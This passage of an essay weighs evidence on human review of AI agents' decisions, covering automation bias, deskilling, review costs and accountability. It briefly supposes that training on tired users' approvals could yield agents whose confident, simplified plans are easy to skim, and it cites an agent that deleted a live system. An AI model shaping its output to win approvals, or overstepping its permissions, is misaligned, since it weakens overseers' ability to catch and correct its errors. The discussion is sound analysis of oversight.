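The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the live video. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system but still performed some procedures without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months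 after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI. The difference was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign procedures at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate without AI would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Seasonal differences or an existing trend could also lower the rate. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but three months on either side is too short to rule out these explanations.

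A Norwegian study published in June 2026 is the closest thing to a replication, and it found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

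| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the results are still compatible with a modest loss, of up to 24% lower odds of finding a polyp. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

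Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though the study followed only six. The evidence on colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and it concerns a visual skill. It is unknown how quickly people lose the ability to judge a contract or an agent's plan.

### More output than people can review

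In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make all of these problems worse. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences. The agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for permission, users stop paying attention to what they approve.

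As the agent takes over the work, its user also gets out of practice and loses track of what is going on. Mitchell and her co-authors connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could produce agents whose plans are confident, simplified and easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

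This is a position paper, and its steps have unequal support. Good evidence exists that people accept wrong advice, while the evidence on skill loss is mixed and the training loop is a hypothesis. The paper answers three objections:

- People may adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the work proceeds.
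- Better explanations may solve the problem. The reply is that people rarely study explanations closely and may find wrong ones persuasive. An experiment cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) supports this, since visual explanations did not eliminate the harm that biased AI recommendations did to doctors' accuracy.
- Better-aligned AI may make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such systems.

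Most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or makes conceptual arguments, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead followed a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026 they had nearly done so, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

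The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number of changes with no human review increased about ninefold.

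The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra changes by approving them quickly.

This did not visibly lower quality. Engineers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. These coarse measures would miss security flaws, or code that becomes hard to maintain years later. Much of the earlier human review may also have caught little. Software has automatic tests that legal briefs and treatment plans lack, so these results do not show that other professions could review less without consequences.

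### What a review is worth

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors prevents 12 and leaves eight. At $50 a case, reviewing all 1,000 decisions costs $50,000, so review saves money when the average error costs more than about $4,170.

In general, with an error rate $e$, a catch rate $c$ and a cost $k$ per review, it pays when the cost of an error $L$ satisfies

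$$L > \frac{k}{e\,c}.$$

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. The middle row below uses the 34% catch rate implied by the dermatology study. Doctors in that study ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors left | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 12 | 8 | $4,170 |
| 34% | 6.8 | 13.2 | $7,350 |
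| 10% | 2 | 18 | $25,000 |

A careless review may also be cheap. If a reviewer glances at each case for $5 and catches 10% of errors, the review pays for itself if an error costs at least $2,500. By this measure the quick review is better value than the careful one, but it misses 18 errors instead of eight. A company that only checks whether its review pays for itself could therefore end up with very little protection.

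The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. If a reviewer wrongly overrules a share $w$ of the correct ones, the number of errors after $N$ reviews is

$$N\bigl[e(1-c) + (1-e)w\bigr].$$

At a 60% catch rate, review does more harm than good once $w$, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, exceeds about 1.2%, if both kinds of error are equally harmful. In the dermatology study, doctors ended with a wrong answer in 10% of the decisions where CORA was right. They were answering difficult questions with a less accurate system, so the 10% would not carry over directly. But when an agent is right 98% of the time, even a low rate of mistaken corrections can outweigh the errors caught.

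Improving the agent can also leave fewer errors than reviewing its output. Without review, an agent with a 0.5% error rate makes five errors in 1,000 decisions, fewer than the eight that remain after review in the original example. Reviewing this agent's output would be worth the expense only if an error cost more than about $16,700, and reviewers who rarely see errors might catch a smaller share of them.

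### Comparing designs for review

Mitchell and her co-authors propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This should reduce the agent's influence on them, and it records how often they change their minds. Everett and colleagues tested the order. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who did their own analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

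Judging first therefore has no proven advantage in accuracy. But the trial did not plant errors, so it doesn't show which order protects better against wrong advice. All the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI.

The order also affected the AI. When doctors went first, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. An analysis that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is of little use as a check on them. A harness could prevent this influence by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has finished its own analysis.

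Warnings about individual cases did better in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other LLMs. Doctors in that half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either could be responsible. A light that wrongly shows green might also increase trust in a bad answer, and LLM judges missed many errors in the tests of failed runs described earlier.

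The evidence for other designs is mostly argument and calculation. The next table compares several of these designs on the same 1,000 decisions. The calculations assume that a reviewer catches 60% of errors, each review costs $50, two reviewers miss errors independently, and the riskiest fifth of cases contains half of the errors.

| Design | Cost | Errors left | Cost per error caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
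| One reviewer for every case | $50,000 | 8 | $4,170 |
| Two reviewers for every case | $100,000 | 3.2 | $5,950 |
| One reviewer for a random tenth | $5,000 | 18.8 | $4,170 |
| One reviewer for the riskiest fifth | $10,000 | 14 | $1,670 |

Reviewing a random sample prevents few errors, but it can show whether the agent is getting worse. The sample has to be large enough, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find none in about 30% of samples of 100 cases.

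Planted errors, which Mitchell and her co-authors also recommend, measure the reviewer instead. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 45% and 75%. A company could respond to a low rate by giving the reviewer a break, other work or more training. The paper warns that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

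A second reader helps less if both readers trust the same misleading source or if each expects the other to check, as the partners in the Illinois case did. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest adding a second person for consequential actions and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approval. None of the experiments above compares one reader with two.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that software stop an agent for human review before predefined actions and let routine work continue, partly because frequent requests make people review less carefully. The main benefit is that people can correct mistakes before they take effect. For example, correcting a payment before it leaves the account is easier than recovering the money. This is still a design proposal. A check at the end can also miss an earlier mistake, because the person approving a payment may see a plausible amount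 and have no sign that the agent took it from the wrong receipt.

A fair comparison would randomly assign reviewers to these designs and give them the same agent output, with errors as rare as in real work. At a 2% error rate, each reviewer would have to read about 50 cases to see one error, so the study would take far more of their time than one with six written cases.

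## Arguments for keeping decisions with human experts

Some arguments for leaving decisions with doctors, lawyers and compliance officers assume that these experts get more cases right than agents do, and those arguments could fail as models improve. Others would apply even to an agent that made fewer mistakes than the experts, so knowing the exact error rates of agents and reviewers would not settle who should decide.

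### What experts know and notice

The argument from context is that human experts should decide because the right decision sometimes depends on facts that they know but that the agent doesn't, since no record contains them. For example, a family doctor may know that a patient's husband used to sort her pills and that he died last month.

This argument fails if the agent is more accurate than the doctor in real cases, including those with missing facts. A high score on written cases doesn't show this, because somebody has already chosen the facts in them. Even when the doctor knows a fact that the agent lacks, she may not need to make the decision herself, because she could add the fact to the record and let the agent continue. The legal scholar Huq (2020) argues similarly in *A Right to a Human Decision* that when a government tool's data lacks something relevant, fixing the data helps everyone,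 while correcting one person's case may delay the fix. Fixing the data works best for facts that designers can anticipate.

Unusual cases are a stronger reason to involve experts. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists rare diseases and complex cases among those that may still need human judgement. This reason holds if agents do worst on cases unlike those they were built for, and if experts recognise such cases and handle them better. Both could be true even if the agent were more accurate overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are unusual. An expert who gets 4% of ordinary cases and 15% of unusual ones wrong makes 51 errors, while an agent that gets 1% and 30% wrong makes 39.

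| Who decides | Errors in ordinary cases | Errors in unusual cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert decides everything | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Agent decides everything | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Agent passes every unusual case to the expert | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Agent passes on only half of them | 9 | 22.5 | 31.5 |

The agent outperforms the expert, but the two together do better than either alone. This supports giving experts only the unusual cases, and the benefit depends on identifying those cases. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which examines AI prescribing, proposes that the agent act alone when it is confident and call a clinician when it is not. This requires the agent to be calibrated, so that when it reports 95% confidence, it is right about 95% of the time. An agent can be well calibrated on average and still be confidently wrong about an unusual patient, whose case would then never reach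 the clinician.

Experts also see exceptions where there are none, so letting them make exceptions can do more harm than good. Huq cites studies in which probation officers overrode a statistical tool's estimate of whether someone would reoffend, and made the predictions less accurate overall. Those tools predicted a single outcome from a few facts, so the result may not apply to a diagnosis or a legal argument.

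Experts may also notice when someone is asking the wrong question. A tenant may ask a lawyer to contest a rent increase when the more urgent problem is an eviction deadline. A correct answer to his question could still leave him homeless, so if experts notice such problems and agents do not, experts should handle the case. Most tests can't show whether experts are better at this, because they give the agent the right question and score its answer. In one of the office tests described earlier, an agent did stop to question an inadequate certificate. If agents became better than lawyers at this too, it would no longer be a reason to keep such cases with lawyers.

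One reply to all three arguments is that experts make mistakes. Solove and Matsumi (2023) object in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human failings do not show that a machine would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the expert does better either, which would require comparing the two on the same cases.

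The comparison between agents and experts should also include people who don't get to see an expert. If a doctor is right 97% of the time but only half of the patients can see one in time, an agent that is right 95% of the time may prevent more harm. Requiring a doctor's decision would protect the patients who get an appointment but leave the others without a timely decision.

### Who answers for a mistake

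The philosopher Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that machines which learn can leave nobody responsible:

1. People bear responsibility for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. Nobody can predict or control exactly what a learning machine will do.
3. When such a machine causes harm, it may therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

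One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who receives a false alarm may suffer distress and expense. The programmer can reply that the program works as well as anyone could make it, and that its limits were known.

This becomes an argument for human experts if we add that somebody must be answerable for every serious decision. Matthias did not draw that conclusion. He considered having an expert confirm each diagnosis, but rejected the idea because the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist. If every machine could have its own expert, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. His objection holds for a remote clinic, but it overlooks places where experts are available but short of time, since checking a diagnosis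 may take less time than making one.

A more accurate agent that harmed one patient in 10,000 instead of one in 100 would leave fewer victims, but each of them would still have nobody to hold responsible.

According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), fatalists think the gap cannot be closed, while deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage, because a machine cannot bear responsibility and all of it remains with the people who designed, deployed and operated the system. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) likewise trace an agent's deletion of a company's live system to the people who set its permissions, trained it and approved its use. They warn that calling the agent "autonomous" hides those choices. But they also think agents make responsibility harder to assign, because no single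 person controls the whole chain of causes and the agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

These replies are right that people made choices, but Matthias could answer that none of them foresaw the particular mistake. A hospital that runs an agent with a 1% error rate on 10,000 cases knows that about 100 will go wrong, even if it cannot say which. That knowledge makes it responsible for taking the risk and compensating the victims, but is a weaker reason to blame an employee for one particular error. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because it does not guarantee how a machine will behave in a given case, but we hold companies liable for predictable accidents without such a guarantee.

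Firms can bear this liability without a human making each decision, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. Assigning liability is harder when a task involves many copies of several models and nobody can tell which one caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing a group of agents inside a corporation that victims can sue. The owners could lose their investment, and courts could pursue their other assets if the owners had underfunded the corporation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers holding the AI itself accountable, partly because some agents may have no identifiable owner.

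Being answerable involves more than paying compensation, though. Matthias also describes a responsible person as someone who can explain their intentions, or who rightly attracts resentment or gratitude. A patient may want the person who made the decision to explain it and, if it was reckless, to lose the right to practise. A corporation can pay damages and lose a licence, but it may not be able to satisfy the wish to see someone punished. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require a named person to answer for using the agent, but a weaker reason to require that person to make every decision.

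### Reviewers who only absorb the blame

Putting a person's name on a decision can make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people take the blame for an automated system that they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people behind it.

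One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but others had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

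A plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada could lead human referees to sign decisions they had not properly checked. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes a report that AI would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would sign the decision or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Agreeing would take less work than disagreeing, and five minutes is not enough to read a long transcript.

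Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and identified two flaws (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). People generally cannot provide the oversight that the policies expect, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. Vendors and agencies can then shift the blame for the tools' mistakes to low-level staff. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, point out that people have to catch the mistakes of tools that were supposed to make up for human deficiencies.

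Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned human review works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, who have far more control over it than the referee does. Private firms have no equivalent public process, though a regulator could demand the same evidence from them.

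To answer for a decision, a reviewer needs the evidence behind it, enough time to read it, and the power to refuse without penalty. Without these, the reviewer is not really the person deciding, so the argument from accountability does not support human review.

### Reasons and a chance to object

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until an official took the trouble to investigate. Huq takes this case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil to test the right to a human decision.

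The argument for a right to a human decision is that people deserve reasons for decisions that seriously affect them and a chance to object, and that only a human can give reasons and listen to objections. The argument applies even if a machine would decide more accurately, because someone whom an agency correctly refuses still deserves to know why.

Huq accepts that Taylor's case is troubling but thinks the right would be a poor remedy. Human review can introduce more errors than it removes. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Also, when review is available on request, the people who appeal are not always the ones who suffered a mistake. Wealth and education may predict appeals better than the merits do, and a reviewer cannot easily tell honest claims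 from false ones.

Huq also does not think that human decisions always respect people more. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have an official judge her in a few minutes than to answer a machine's questions. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge tools that rely on bad data or violate privacy or equality. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on Huq's article, says that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time.

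More recent work is also critical of the right. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European version has protected neither accuracy nor dignity, and looks for other ways to support human agency. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend a narrower right for individuals to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules that govern the system as a whole.

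Using both safeguards together seems better than using either alone. An audit may show that a background check is accurate for 99% of applicants without revealing that Taylor is in the other 1%. She has the strongest reason to find that mistake, and often has the information to prove it. Neither safeguard requires a human to make the first decision.

Humans may also no longer be the only ones who can give reasons. An LLM can write a clear explanation and respond to an objection. Its explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but human explanations can be unreliable in the same way. The best argument for having a human hear appeals is that some objections ask for an exception to the rule or claim that the rule is unfair, and an official can have the authority to act on them. Huq's analysis concerns government decisions, so it leaves open what doctors and lawyers owe the people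 they serve.

### Choices that belong to the patient or client

A client may have to choose between accepting £40,000 now and going to trial with a 60% chance of winning £100,000. The trial is worth £60,000 on average, but settling may be sensible if she would lose her home without the money. Even an agent that estimated the odds perfectly could not work out from them how much risk she should take.

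Some decisions, such as whether to settle a lawsuit, depend on how people weigh different outcomes. The person who bears the consequences has the right to do that weighing, so these decisions need that person's consent, however accurate the agent is. But this is a reason to leave the decision with the client rather than the expert, because a lawyer who settled without the client's consent would wrong the client just as an agent would.

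Experts still have a role because a person has to understand a choice to consent to it. How a lawyer or an agent presents the options can also influence the person's answer. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes a chronic-illness agent that refers a decision to a clinician whenever it conflicts with the patient's stated preferences. This is a reasonable safeguard as long as the clinician discusses the conflict with the patient instead of settling it for them.

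Consent cannot justify every decision. For example, a bank does not ask customers' permission to report them for suspected money laundering. Deciding how many innocent customers a bank may report to catch one criminal is a value judgment that belongs to the public, so lawmakers and regulators should make it instead of leaving it to an agent or the officer on duty.

### Keeping a profession able to work

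Agents will sometimes fail or be unavailable, and somebody has to check and improve them. If people need regular practice to do this, and lose it when agents decide everything, they must keep making some decisions. The evidence that skills decline is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. If skills do decline, a more accurate agent makes the problem worse because people have fewer reasons to step in.

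Letting doctors decide cases to stay in practice leads to more errors when the agent is more accurate. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong and doctors get 3% wrong, giving doctors 1,000 cases for practice would cause ten extra errors, and those patients would not benefit from the practice. The doctors could instead decide first and then see whether the agent disagreed, which would keep them in practice and might prevent many of the extra errors. Simulated cases would put no patients at risk, but they may not preserve the skill of questioning and examining a real person.

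Another reason to keep people involved in legal decisions is that courts develop the law by deciding new disputes and publishing their reasons. Huq acknowledges that machine decisions could slow this process, though he thinks it depends on whether other institutions could develop the rules instead. The argument supports keeping judges and lawyers in cases that raise new questions, but does little to justify their time on claims identical to many already decided.

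### Three ways to divide decisions

One position is that a human should always decide. Some people who work on AI in healthcare lean this way. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) says, "we don't like autonomy here." This makes it clear who is accountable, but only if that person has time for each case. It also keeps all the delay and expense of human decisions.

A second position sets a threshold, based on an act's stakes and reversibility, above which a human decides. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets out four levels for a bank. The agent carries out minor, reversible acts alone, people check intermediate ones afterwards, a person approves riskier ones in advance, and some acts are off limits to the agent. The proposal leaves the thresholds themselves, which are the difficult part, for later work. Small acts can also add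 up to serious harm. Another interviewee in the healthcare study warned that, given enough patients, unreviewed notes in permanent records would eventually lead to terrible mistakes. A threshold should therefore account for how often an agent repeats an act as well as the harm that one act can do.

The third position is to let *proven systems decide alone*, with a right of appeal to a human. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a reported Estonian project to design an agent that would rule on claims of up to €7,000, with appeal to a human judge. But proving that a system is reliable takes many cases. Even 3,000 independently checked decisions without a serious error would show only that the true rate of such errors is probably below one in 1,000, and a new model would need new evidence. Appeals help only people who know that something has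 gone wrong and can still undo it.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes letting a patient or clinician request human review before an agent's output leads to clinical action. This avoids some irreversible harm without requiring an expert for every case. But where experts are scarce, the wait for a review may be long.

| Decision | Human always decides | Threshold | Proven system with appeal |
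|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescription | A clinician approves every renewal. | The agent renews low-risk drugs for stable patients and passes on the rest. | The agent renews or refuses, and the patient can ask for a clinician. |
| Court filing | A lawyer checks and signs every document. | The agent files routine notices, and a lawyer approves legal arguments. | The agent files, and a person deals with objections afterwards. |
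| Suspicious-transaction report | An officer decides on every alert. | The agent closes low-risk alerts, and an officer decides on the rest. | The agent reports or closes, but the customer cannot appeal a report kept secret from them. |

A threshold for human review suits repeat prescriptions best. Requiring a clinician to approve every renewal could leave a patient without blood-pressure tablets for days, and Utah's pilot already reserves the riskier decisions for people. Renewing for one month instead of a year would make a mistake easier to correct. An appeal is a weaker safeguard because a patient who wrongly loses a prescription will probably complain, but one whose drug is slowly damaging her kidneys may feel well and have no reason to. The agent should also ask patients whether they still want the drug, since that choice is theirs.

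For legal arguments in a court filing, the best choice is to have a lawyer decide every time. Relying on appeals instead would leave the opponent and the judge to find the mistakes, as MacMull had to in the *Flycatcher* case. A more accurate agent would reduce that burden, but the court would still need someone it could question and discipline, and the client would still have to agree to any concession. An agent could safely handle routine notices, such as a change of address, without a lawyer's decision if the rules allowed it. Requiring a lawyer is hardest to defend when people cannot afford one. They are already responsible for what they file, often without the knowledge to check it, and denying them a reliable agent would leave them with less help.

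The suspicious-transaction report needs a human decision because a customer who doesn't know about a report cannot contest it, so the third position loses its main safeguard. Nobody will appeal a wrongly closed alert either. Customers could easily evade a threshold based on amount alone by splitting payments, so the bank would have to consider the pattern of payments and links to other accounts. It would also have to have people check a sample of closed alerts.

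An officer should decide the remaining cases, but an officer who received 200 in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. That officer can go to prison for failing to report, so the arrangement could easily become a moral crumple zone. Under Green's test, the bank would have to show, before adopting the agent, that an officer with this workload can catch the agent's mistakes.
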